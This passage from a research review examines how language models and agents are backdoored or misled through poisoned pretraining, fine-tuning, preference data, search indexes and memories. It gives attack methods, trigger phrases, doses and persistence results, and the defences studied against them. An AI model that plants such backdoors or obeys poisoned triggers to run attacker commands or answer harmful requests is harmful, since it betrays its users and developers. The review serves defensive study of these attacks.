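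They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The German backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

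Where the poisoned examples came in the data mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Spreading them evenly worked best. When they all came first, enough clean examples afterwards brought the Llama backdoor's success rate close to zero. When they all came last, 100 were enough to plant the backdoor but 20 were not. Late poison failed altogether if the learning rate declined over the run, as it often does.

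### Why the count may matter more than the share

The usual explanation is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger. Suppose 250 pages have taught Pell to recommend tallybrook after "copper heron", and Pell's developer then adds a million pages about gardening and tax law. The phrase "copper heron" doesn't appear on those pages, so Pell never has to predict what follows it. Training corrects a prediction only when the model makes it and gets it wrong, so the planted association stays in place even as the share of poison shrinks towards zero.

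This explanation is a conjecture. Souly and colleagues measured the pattern without isolating its cause, and they mention another possible cause, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would make up for the dilution. Their clean-training results also rule out the strictest version of the explanation, because text without the trigger did weaken the backdoor, presumably through catastrophic forgetting. A direct test would be to add clean documents in which normal text follows the trigger and check whether the attacker then needs more poison. Souly and colleagues did not run this test in pretraining.

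Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training steps on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce this effect.

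They explain it with a small regression model. Suppose the training program has to divide the credit for the German between two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name Michael. In the poisoned lists the two always occur together, so the data fix only their sum:

credit for task + credit for name = 1

The program's preference for small weights then determines how the credit is divided, and in this account it gives more to the task. A tester who asks Michael's questions about other things sees nothing unusual. The clean lists have the task without the name or the German source, which forces the credit for the task towards 0 and the credit for the name towards 1, creating a backdoor.

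The effect also appeared in other set-ups. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier on 500 handwritten digits with a white patch and the false label 7. The classifier labelled 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7, and adding 9,000 clean digits to the training set raised this to 60.5%. In a third experiment, on old-fashioned bird names, one model trained on 600 poisoned examples in a large clean set adopted a 19th-century manner in 77.3% of its answers to Michael. With only 100 poisoned examples in a set of the same size, the figure was 7.7%. The backdoor needed some minimum number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data could not make up for having too few.

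Clean text that closely resembles the poison but lacks the trigger therefore seems to teach the model what the trigger is for, while unrelated text seems to weaken the effect somewhat. All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning and small networks, so it supports the explanation without proving it for pretraining on the web. Still, it suggests that ordinary pages about installing software could help Pell's attacker by showing the model what advice looks like when "copper heron" is absent.

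### When clean text argues back

If the explanation is right, a false belief about a common topic should be harder to plant than a backdoor, because many clean pages contradict it. To make Pell believe that a famous software package is unsafe, an attacker has to compete with every page that describes it as safe, so the poisoned share of pages on that topic should matter.

The evidence is mixed. In the experiment with comments that favoured one company over its rival, Graf and colleagues found that the bias grew steadily with the dose. In their smallest model, before instruction tuning, the preference for the attacker's side rose by 3.0 percentage points with 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, by 9.5 with 0.01% and by 18.6 with 0.1%. Unlike in the gibberish experiment, the effect had no sudden onset. But they set the dose as a share of the tokens, so the share and the count of poisoned data rose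 together, and we cannot tell from the results which of them strengthened the bias.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) reports on models that continued pretraining on false statements about facts they had already learned. One model changed its answer to a question from "puck" to "ball". Concrete facts that occur often in ordinary text shifted more than specialised ones, although one might expect frequent repetition to make a fact harder to dislodge. The change came in abrupt steps. When all of the new data was poisoned, about 100,000 tokens were enough for a visible shift, but that data contained no true statements to counter the false ones. Perhaps contradicting text protects a model only while it is still part of the training data. If so, the contents of each new crawl would matter more than anything the model was trained on years ago.

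General damage to a model's quality does follow the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed random poison into pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. With ε for the poisoned share, they found

(perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. They prove that if the model responded smoothly to poison near an ideal clean solution, a would generally be 2, so that a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they attribute this to rare but informative examples in the data. Either way, an attacker who wants to make a model generally worse must keep up with the growth of its training set, and one who wants a single hidden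 response apparently need not.

### Poison that never contains the payload

In all the pretraining backdoor experiments described so far, the trigger and the payload appear next to each other in the data, so a search could in principle find them. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) removed both from the training data. They intended the method as a defence that lets a dataset's owner plant a secret in the data and later check whether someone's model has learned it and so must have trained on the data.

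The secret consists of a prompt of random tokens and a short random response. Neither appears in the training set. To teach it anyway, Bouaziz and colleagues used the gradient, the list of changes to the weights that a given text calls for during training. First they took a clean model and computed the gradient that would make it give the secret response to the secret prompt. Then they searched for other texts whose gradients point in nearly the same direction, by maximising

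cos(gradient of the secret, gradient of the poisoned text)

A cosine of 1 would mean that training on the poisoned text moves the weights in exactly the same direction as training on the secret would. Because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, they adjusted the token probabilities at each position and then sampled the final text from them. They scattered these texts through the data, with repetitions, and trained new models of 135 million to 1.4 billion weights from different random starting points.

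Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough, but the test for success was lenient. The secret response only had to be among, for example, the model's 20 most likely next tokens, out of a vocabulary of 49,136. A given token would land there by chance about once in 2,500 tries, so even a modest hit rate proves that the model was trained on the data. For the largest model, the odds of a false alarm were below 1 in 10^55. An attacker would want the payload to be the most likely token, which is harder to achieve. Planting the secret openly also worked better than the indirect method.

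The attacker also needs the victim's tokenizer, knowledge of the model's design, and enough computing power to train their own model. The poisoned texts read as word salad, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Removing duplicates would presumably remove some of them too. The method therefore looks like a poor practical option for a web author. For now, *Winter Soldier* is mainly a warning that searching the data for the payload cannot prove that a model has no backdoor.

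### Harder payloads, larger models and real pipelines

Gibberish is easy to teach, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to an answer in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that work in a computer's command line, using clean data at every stage after pretraining. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 tries produced the command.

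With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the model with 4 billion weights produced the command on 92.7% of the prompts that contained the trigger, a file path containing a certain company's name. Allowing 32 tries per prompt inflates that figure, since a success rate of about 8% per try could produce it. When the trigger was a string of rare characters hidden in an unrelated task, the average was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses for this weaker trigger, with one run per dose. The table compares them with the gibberish experiment.

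| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion weights | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Reliable gibberish |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | Command on 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | Command on 0.8% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights | 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | Command on 20.0% of prompts |

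About as much poison as reliably produced gibberish hardly ever produced the command. This is the best reason not to quote 250 documents as the amount needed for any backdoor. It doesn't quite refute the claim that the number needed stays constant as the dataset grows, because Hu and colleagues tested only one dataset size, 100 billion tokens. Their agents had also gone through further training, which can weaken a backdoor, whereas Souly and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining. Hu and colleagues also did not try the small doses with the file-path trigger, which had worked far better at the high dose.

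The wording of the poison mattered as much as its quantity. The 92.7% came from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note that a certain path calls for a certain command. Documents that acted out the behaviour as a conversation achieved 3.2% with the same dose. An estimate of the necessary dose based on one style of poison could therefore be far too high or far too low.

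Other replications are partial. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers planted two backdoors in a single model with about a billion weights during pretraining. One made the model produce gibberish and took 0.01% of the data, and the other made it repeat the user's prompt and took 0.1%. Both worked when triggered. This confirms the attack, but because the dataset had only one size, it doesn't confirm that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the dataset grows. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) does vary the size. It found that 100 poisoned examples made a fine-tuned model leak private training data about equally well in sets of 2,500 and 10,000 examples, and 50 often did nearly as well. The sizes differ only fourfold, but the payload is more harmful than gibberish and the trigger is a topic.

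Only a large laboratory can settle whether these results hold for the largest models. The largest model in the gibberish experiment had 13 billion weights. Carlini and colleagues cite 11 trillion training tokens for a model of 500 billion weights. The same 420,000 poisoned tokens would be 0.000004% of that data, some 40 times more dilute than anything Souly and colleagues tested. But when Hu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same amount of text, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. If larger models keep getting better at picking up rare patterns, dilution may not protect them. Both experiments, however, tested only three or four model sizes.

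Neither team sent its poison through a curation pipeline, and quality filters are designed to remove text like half a page of random tokens. The prose documents of Hu and colleagues would probably fare better, though they did not test this. Length also complicates combining the figure of 250 documents with the estimated chance that a planted comment gets into the training data. The comments in that estimate were about 50 tokens long, so 250 of them contain 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the poison that Souly and colleagues used. If the backdoor depends on how many separate times the model encounters the trigger, 250 short comments may be enough. But if it depends on the total amount of poisoned text, the attacker would have to place about 8,400. Souly and colleagues did not vary the length of their documents, so their results fit either possibility.

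## What happens to the corruption as the system goes on learning?

Most of the experiments on dose tested a model soon after it had learned the backdoor, but a system that keeps learning also trains on later crawls, which can help or harm the attacker. New training tends to overwrite old associations, including planted ones. However, methods for reducing catastrophic forgetting protect planted associations as readily as legitimate ones. The outcome depends on how the developer updates the model, what the new data contain and whether the attacker keeps publishing poisoned material.

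### A toy model of fading and topping up

The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose Pell's developer updates the existing weights every three months. Each update keeps 80% of the attacker's effect, and fresh poison adds 10 percentage points:

effect after the update = 0.8 × effect before it + 10

Suppose the effect starts at zero, each update keeps 80% of the existing effect, and new poison adds 10 points each time. The effect is then 10 points after the first update, 18 after the second and 24.4 after the third. It levels off at 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 points, where each update removes as much as the new poison adds. If the attacker then stops publishing, about 11% of the effect (0.8^10 = 0.107) remains after ten more updates, or 5.4 of the 50 points.

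Ten updates take Pell two and a half years, but they would take about two days in a system with a new checkpoint every five hours, like Cursor's coding agent. The result is also sensitive to how much of the effect each update keeps. If each kept 90% instead of 80%, the same supply of poison would push the effect towards 100 points, and 35% of the effect would remain ten updates after the attacker stopped. If the developer instead retrained from scratch each time, nothing would carry over in the weights, and only the poison in the newest dataset would matter.

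Real backdoors may not fade at a constant rate. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, the decline was closer to logarithmic, which is much slower in the long run.

### Why some backdoors fade and others last

The best evidence that backdoors fade comes from small image classifiers. Guo and colleagues trained a network on five tasks in turn, each with two new kinds of photograph, and poisoned only the first task. They compared three standard backdoors: the fixed mark from *BadNets*, a mark that varies from picture to picture, and a "clean-label" attack, which adds a faint trigger but leaves the labels correct. At first, the network classified a dog picture containing the trigger as a cat, and the trigger influenced the result most. After two or three new tasks, the dog's face had the most influence and the network classified the picture as a dog again. With a different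 learning algorithm, the clean-label attack failed on this picture after one new task.

The three backdoors that Guo and colleagues tested in continual learning clearly weakened, but they must still have worked on many pictures in the later tasks. Their average success rates over all five tasks were 73% to 75%, whereas a backdoor that worked perfectly for two tasks and never afterwards would average only 40%. The paper's conclusion that existing backdoors do not persist in continual learning therefore seems too strong.

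Learning new tasks weakens a backdoor by changing the weights it depends on, but some weights change much more than others. Guo and colleagues picked the 200 neurons that mattered most for the first task and 200 others at random. After four more tasks, the important neurons had changed by an average of 0.05 and the random ones by 0.36. Any two tasks shared at most 6.4% of the neurons they relied on, so later training could leave the first task's neurons mostly unchanged.

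Guo and colleagues then built an attack around these stable neurons. The attacker controls the training of one task and finds the 2% of neurons that the training error depends on most. The attacker adds a fixed amount to the weights of most of these neurons, then trains the network on pictures with the trigger. All later tasks are clean. Guo and colleagues tested the attack with six continual learning algorithms, two kinds of network and three datasets. The lowest success rate in the 36 combinations was 82%. When they put the trigger into randomly chosen neurons instead, the attack failed from the second task onwards, which is good evidence that the attack lasted because of the choice of neurons.

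The attack also worked on text. The researchers added the name of a baseball player, Ray Lankford, to posts from a hockey newsgroup and trained a classifier to file them under baseball. The attack succeeded 93.4% of the time on average over ten tasks, and still succeeded 85% of the time in the last one.

A web author can't choose neurons, set their weights or run a whole stage of training. Guo and colleagues also describe a second attack, in which the attacker alters the code that computes the training error. The altered code generates poisoned examples in every task, so the attack's success is due to repeated poisoning as much as persistence. Both attacks threaten developers who download someone else's model or training code. The fading of the three standard backdoors is more relevant to poison that arrives through web pages.

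### When protecting old knowledge protects the poison

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, give a general formula for methods that penalise changes to the weights. In its simplest version, where each weight has its own penalty h, every update looks for the weights w that minimise

error on the new data + ½ × sum of h × (w − old w)²

Consider a single weight that poison has pushed away from its clean value. If a measures how strongly clean new data pull it back, and the error grows with the square of the distance, the solution is

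distance after the update = h/(a + h) × distance before it

When h is four times a, the update keeps 80% of the distance, as in the toy model. A stronger penalty keeps more of it. If the new data don't involve this weight, a is zero and the whole distance remains, whatever the penalty. This is roughly what happens to a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in clean text.

The penalty also slows the weight's movement towards poisoned data. This makes it useful while the model is clean, but it slows recovery once poison is in the weights.

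Replay has a different weakness in that it can repeat the attack. Clean old examples pull the model back towards honest behaviour, but the store may also contain poisoned ones. Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026) point out in a conceptual analysis, *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, that replay can bring these back at every update. Suppose 250 poisoned pages enter one of Pell's crawls, and the developer saves a random 10% of each crawl for replay. About 25 of the poisoned pages end up in the store. If the developer replays the whole store in each of the next five updates, Pell trains on poisoned pages about 125 more times, even if the attacker has taken every page offline.

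Experiments on image classifiers show how wrong labels affect continual learning. *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2022) reports that accuracy fell as more of the stored examples had wrong labels. *PACOL* (2023) tested replay with synthetic old data generated by a second network. This method was more vulnerable than penalty-based methods, even though the synthetic data might be expected to act as a correct memory. False labels on 1% of the data were enough to significantly reduce accuracy on the targeted task.

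Hu and Duan, by contrast, found that replaying clean examples helped when attacks were rare. When attacks were frequent, replay did worse than penalties because nothing limited how far the poison in each new batch could move the weights. A system that uses replay therefore still needs to check which examples it stores.

The protective side effect also appears in language models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on several tasks, especially with methods designed to reduce forgetting, made a backdoor last longer. The attacker plants the backdoor before the model's release and cannot influence later training, but designs the backdoor to survive that training. The effect may therefore be weaker for ordinary web poison.

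### One poisoned task can damage the others

Poisoning can also cause general damage without planting a backdoor. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this damage an attacker can do by poisoning a single task. The attacker supplies the data for that task but knows nothing about earlier or later ones and has no access to the model. The attacker simply applies a standard distortion, such as blur, to the training pictures and leaves the labels correct.

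In one version, the attacker distorts every class in the task. In another, the attacker distorts only half of the classes, so the network can use the blur to tell them from the others and doesn't need to learn what the pictures show. Pawlak and colleagues tested networks that keep no old examples and rely on penalties or on the old network's outputs to preserve what they have learned.

When a network was trained on all the classes together, distorting some of them did not reduce its performance on the others. When the same distorted classes arrived as one task in a sequence, performance fell on both earlier and later classes. In joint training, clean pictures of the other classes are present throughout and keep the network's general features useful. In a sequence, the network adapts to the distorted pictures alone, and the next task starts from that altered network.

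Their attacker can corrupt an entire task, whereas a web author usually controls a tiny part of a crawl, but smaller and more frequent updates narrow this gap. The 420,000 poisoned tokens in the gibberish experiment would be 0.004% of a refresh with 10 billion tokens, but 4.2% of an update with 10 million. Frequent small updates could therefore make general damage easier to cause, because it grows with the share of poisoned documents, while a backdoor may depend mostly on their number.

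Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a checkpoint before each task and testing the model after it. They measure how much the average activity in each layer has changed and add up these changes layer by layer. The total grows faster for a poisoned task than for a clean one. If it grows faster than it did for an early task that the developer trusts, the developer restores the checkpoint and skips the new task. An attacker who poisons that early task would corrupt the baseline for this comparison.

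### Repeating a falsehood

For false beliefs, the closest thing to a test of continual pretraining on bad web text is *Layer of Truth*. The researchers took models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and continued their training on statements about 52 subjects. Each statement existed in a true and a false version, written in several styles, such as news and forum posts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they did so 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. (The abstract attributes the figure of over 55% to the whole range from 50% to 100%, which these results don't support.)

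When true and false statements were equally common, the models gave the false answer only about a third of the time, presumably because they had learned the true one earlier. To change Pell's answers about a famous package, an attacker would probably need more false pages than accurate ones in the new crawl. That should be much easier for an obscure subject such as tallybrook, which hardly anyone else writes about.

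The damage was also hard to notice from outside, because the models did not become more hesitant and their scores on alignment tests barely changed, although their commonsense reasoning got worse. But the training data contained only these paired statements. They would be a tiny part of a normal crawl, and training on unrelated text might weaken their effect or leave it unchanged. Each run also kept the share of falsehoods constant, so the results don't show how quickly a model recovers once the falsehoods stop.

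### What survives the making of a chatbot

The clean training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot tests whether poisoning persists. The first large test was *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* in 2024. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned their models on clean conversations and on people's preferences between answers. For the preferences they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

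Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. The first made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, in up to 100% of its answers, and it persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The second made the model repeat its confidential instructions. The third, which had no trigger, made it favour certain products and false facts. The fourth was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but it did not persist. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. In the earlier *Sleeper Agents* experiment, by contrast, a backdoor planted by fine-tuning persisted through safety training.

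The researchers counted poisoning as having survived if it left any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model, so the surviving effect could be small. Graf and colleagues later found that clean instruction tuning removed most of a planted bias between companies. The result for product preferences therefore does not mean that such a bias generally stays strong.

The harmful-request attack may have failed because the clean safety training used the same collection of harmful requests from which the attackers had taken their prompts, and taught the model to answer them safely. Nothing in the clean data dealt with the gibberish trigger. The researchers suggest another reason, that their models were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. The models had learned something from the poison, though, since they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

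In the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, later training left the file-path backdoor almost unchanged. The largest model's success rate, again with 32 tries per prompt, was 92.0% after clean fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The rates for the weaker backdoor, with the rare-character trigger, were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same stages.

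Before any fine-tuning, both success rates were low because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable. A developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning would have underestimated the danger.

Backdoors that attackers plant later, during fine-tuning, can fade more. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports a backdoor that worked every time in agents with 3 and 7 billion weights. Further fine-tuning on clean data reduced its success rate to 49% in the smaller agent and 40% in the larger. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the rates were 55% and 44%, but with 100 test cases for each figure, those small rises could be chance. Still, more clean training doesn't always weaken a backdoor. In another set-up, reinforcement learning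 raised the success rate in the larger agent from 51% to 70%, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

### Poison in more than one stage

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attacks that poison two stages of a chatbot's training. Their backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests that end with "I need an honest answer, no games." In the fine-tuning stage, they altered some of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse. In the DPO stage, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers for some of the requests.

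The table shows the success rates for the smallest model they tested, which has 1.7 billion weights.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The 0.5% in the third row is only about 23 examples. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed budget between the stages works better than spending it all on one. This is true of the first three rows, but the percentages refer to two different datasets, so their sum isn't a real budget. The last row also shows that a larger total can do worse when most of it goes into the earlier stage. Late poison has an advantage because little clean training follows it.

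The interaction was stronger with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate reward model scores the answers. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data had almost no effect after PPO. The same was true of swapping only the preferences used to train the reward model, up to 5% of them. The two attacks worked when combined, except in the smallest model. A developer who tested each dataset separately would therefore have thought both attacks harmless.

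Sanderson and colleagues infer that clean preference training only deactivates the earlier backdoor and leaves it in the weights. Their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because in the successful combinations the backdoored model went straight into a second poisoned stage, with no clean training in between that could have removed the backdoor. They ran one test with a clean stage in between, using poisoned fine-tuning, then clean DPO, then PPO with a poisoned reward model. In that test, clean training suppressed the backdoor well enough that the second attack did not bring it back.

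Hu and colleagues got a different result with their agents. Both teams ran DPO on preferences from the same public collection of conversations about harmful requests. This removed a backdoor that concerned harmful requests, but not the agents' backdoor, which concerned shell commands. Clean training seems to overwrite only the behaviours it covers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also trained on many clean command-line tasks and kept their backdoor. The models also acquired the two backdoors at different stages, and one learned during pretraining may be harder to remove.

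An outside attacker could try something similar by combining web pages with ratings from user accounts, but Sanderson and colleagues did not test this.

### How much poisoning can a learner withstand?

Hu and Duan treat continual poisoning as a game between an attacker and a developer. T tasks arrive one after another. In each round, the developer chooses the penalties on changes to the weights, and the attacker may alter the new data. The attacker tries to maximise the model's excess error, and the developer tries to minimise it. Excess error is the model's total error over all tasks minus the lowest total any single model could achieve. Hu and Duan assume a strong attacker who knows the current model and dataset.

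The attacker is limited in three ways. K is the number of tasks they can poison, and M limits the average squared size of the change to each poisoned task. The third limit is whether the changes may shift the data in a consistent direction or only add noise that averages to zero. Hu and Duan call attacks frequent if K grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays fixed however long training continues. An attack is unbounded if M grows at least as fast as T.

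| Poisoned tasks | Size of each change | Consistent shift? | Can the developer guarantee that the error shrinks towards zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Any | Yes | No |
| A fixed share | Unbounded | No | No |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Either | Yes, by comparing successive tasks |
| A fixed share | Bounded | No | Yes, with suitable penalties |

The first row describes a sustained propaganda campaign. An attacker who keeps shifting the data in the same direction produces a pattern that looks statistically like a real change in the world. A model made to ignore such shifts would also fail to learn real changes. In the toy model, when every update contains fresh poison, the effect settles at 50 points and never falls to zero.

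Hu and Duan's theorem shows that in some cases no method based on penalties can guarantee convergence. This is narrower than the claim in their abstract that "no defense succeeds" against such attacks. The theorem doesn't rule out defences that use other information, such as who published a page, and it doesn't show that every steady campaign succeeds.

For infrequent attacks, they propose a defence that compares successive updates. An obvious test would be to look for an unusually large change in the weights. But a clean task that corrects earlier poison can also cause a large change, so the test could reject the cure. Their method therefore uses the last two changes together:

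score = size of [A × (latest change) − B × (previous change)]

A and B are matrices that are recomputed for each task. They cancel the influence of everything before those two tasks and keep only the features that both tasks share. If the score is far above its recent average, at least one of the two tasks is probably poisoned. The score doesn't identify which one, so the method discards both updates and restores the weights from before them.

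For a simplified linear model, Hu and Duan prove that the remaining error is at most of the order of

K² / (εT)

where ε is the accepted chance of a false alarm at some point during training. With ten poisoned tasks, going from 100 tasks to 1,000 lowers this bound by a factor of ten. But if a tenth of all tasks are poisoned, K is 0.1 × T and the bound becomes 0.01 × T/ε, which grows with time. The guarantee is therefore useful only against an attacker who eventually stops. The proof also assumes that every task follows the same underlying rule and that the attacker changes only the labels.

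The method was tested on two image datasets, each divided into 100 tasks, ten of which were chosen at random and poisoned. It detected every attack, including those on a small non-linear network that the proof doesn't cover. On one of the datasets, accuracy stayed stable during the attacks, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed them. Once the suspicious updates were discarded, the model performed about as well as one that nobody had attacked. However, each alarm also means discarding at least one update that may have been clean.

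Applying this to a large language model would be difficult because the full method stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, or 3 × 10^18 for a billion weights. Hu and Duan suggest an approximation that needs only a few numbers per weight. A more basic limitation is that their defence protects only general accuracy. A few hundred backdoor pages in a huge crawl might change the weights no more than a week of ordinary news does, and they would hardly change the error on normal text, which is what the guarantee covers.

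## Can an agent be corrupted through what it stores, without retraining?

An agent that consults a search index, or keeps notes from one conversation to the next, can misbehave because of planted text even though its weights never change. The attacker doesn't have to wait for a training run or get past the curation pipeline. But the poison is stored as separate entries, which the operator can read and delete. Finding all of them is difficult when the agent writes new entries from old ones.

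### How stored text gets back into an answer

A search index holds passages of text. A small neural network, the embedder, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When a question arrives, the embedder turns it into a vector as well, and the system scores every passage, often with a simple product:

similarity = (vector of the question) · (vector of the passage)

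The system then copies the few highest-scoring passages into the model's prompt before the model answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that the ranking measures similarity and does not account for whether a passage is trustworthy.

A planted passage can therefore work like a backdoor. Suppose Pell has a search index, and an attacker adds a passage that recommends tallybrook for reading spreadsheets. Pell retrieves the passage only when asked about spreadsheets, so the question acts as the trigger and the retrieved text delivers the payload.

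An agent's long-term memory usually works in the same way, except that the agent writes much of what is stored. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the usual loop. When new messages arrive, the system retrieves related memories and gives both to a language model. The model writes new memories, such as facts about the user or a summary of the session, some of them based on earlier memories, and the system indexes them for later. In one test run, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns.

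### Poisoning a search index

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for a successful attack. The system must retrieve the planted text for the target question, and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. They wrote five short false passages for each of 100 factual questions and added them to an index of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. The model then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Without those passages, it had answered 70% correctly.

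Both retrieval and content mattered. The system always retrieved texts that merely repeated the question, but they misled the model only 3% of the time. False passages not tailored for retrieval worked on 69% of the questions and on every question in a second set, so an attacker may need only plausible misinformation.

The result is less impressive than the size of the index suggests, because the system read only five passages per question and the attacker supplied five. The attacker's passages made up about 96% of those retrieved. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when the retrieved texts include more poisoned texts than texts with the correct answer. An obscure subject such as tallybrook should therefore be an easier target here too.

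Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, used a trigger phrase instead of a topic. They searched for a phrase that moves any question containing it into an otherwise empty region of the vector space, and placed their poisoned entries there. Questions with the phrase tend to retrieve those entries, which other questions rarely do. They tested agents that drive, answer questions and look up medical records. Accuracy without the trigger fell by only 0.74 percentage points on average.

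The abstract of *AgentPoison* reports an average success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, but both figures need correcting. In 81.2% of the triggered cases, every retrieved entry was poisoned, but the harmful outcome followed in only 62.6%. For the medical agent, two of about 700 entries were poisoned, or about 0.3%.

Even 62.6% is probably too high, because the measure seems to count ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. One of the question-answering agents answered 49% of the questions wrongly when nobody was attacking it. A rival attack on that agent scored 45.1% on the same measure, although the agent retrieved the poison for only 1.2% of the questions and never took the intended action when it did. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker can write directly to the store and get the trigger phrase into a user's question.

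### Poisoning a memory from outside

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, corrupted an agent's memory without direct access to it. They sent requests as ordinary users of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. Their requests included a false explanation, for instance that one patient's data were now in another patient's file. The agent repeated the explanation in its reasoning and saved the exchange. They then gradually shortened the explanation until the saved requests looked normal. When someone later asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved these records as examples and looked up the wrong person.

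On average, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack requests, and the attack succeeded on 76.8% of later questions. Success ranged from 57.0% for swapped patients to 98.9% for a shopping agent. However, the memories were small, and raising the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100 in the patient test cut the success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. The shopping agent remained almost completely vulnerable. Giving each user a separate memory blocks this attack unless the attacker takes over the victim's account.

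A web author can also reach separate memories if the agent browses the web. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zombie Agents*, where the attacker controlled only web content. The attack succeeded in later, unrelated tasks about 77% of the time when the agent kept its raw history, but only 3% to 15% of the time when it first distilled its experience into short lessons. Summarising therefore filters out much of the poison, but the agent may store what remains as a general rule.

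A planted instruction can persist in an agent that keeps only its most recent text, even though older text soon drops out. In *Zombie Agents*, the instruction made the agent return to the attacker's page before later tasks, and each visit put a fresh copy into memory. The instruction was still in memory after more than 20 rounds. An operator could presumably break the loop by blocking the page. The test of agents with a searchable memory began with 300 tasks that led them to malicious content, which is far more exposure than most web authors can expect.

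In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) exposed an agent once to a planted instruction, appended to the result of a tool call, then let it continue with ordinary tasks over many sessions. They also had a language model refine the instruction through trial runs against each memory system. The table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, did what the attacker wanted.

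| Memory system | What it stores | Plain poison | Refined poison | Mixed tasks after about 50 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | Memory in several layers | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past episodes | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

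Graphiti did well partly because of how it retrieves. In one case the researchers inspected, it had stored the planted text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that left the text out.

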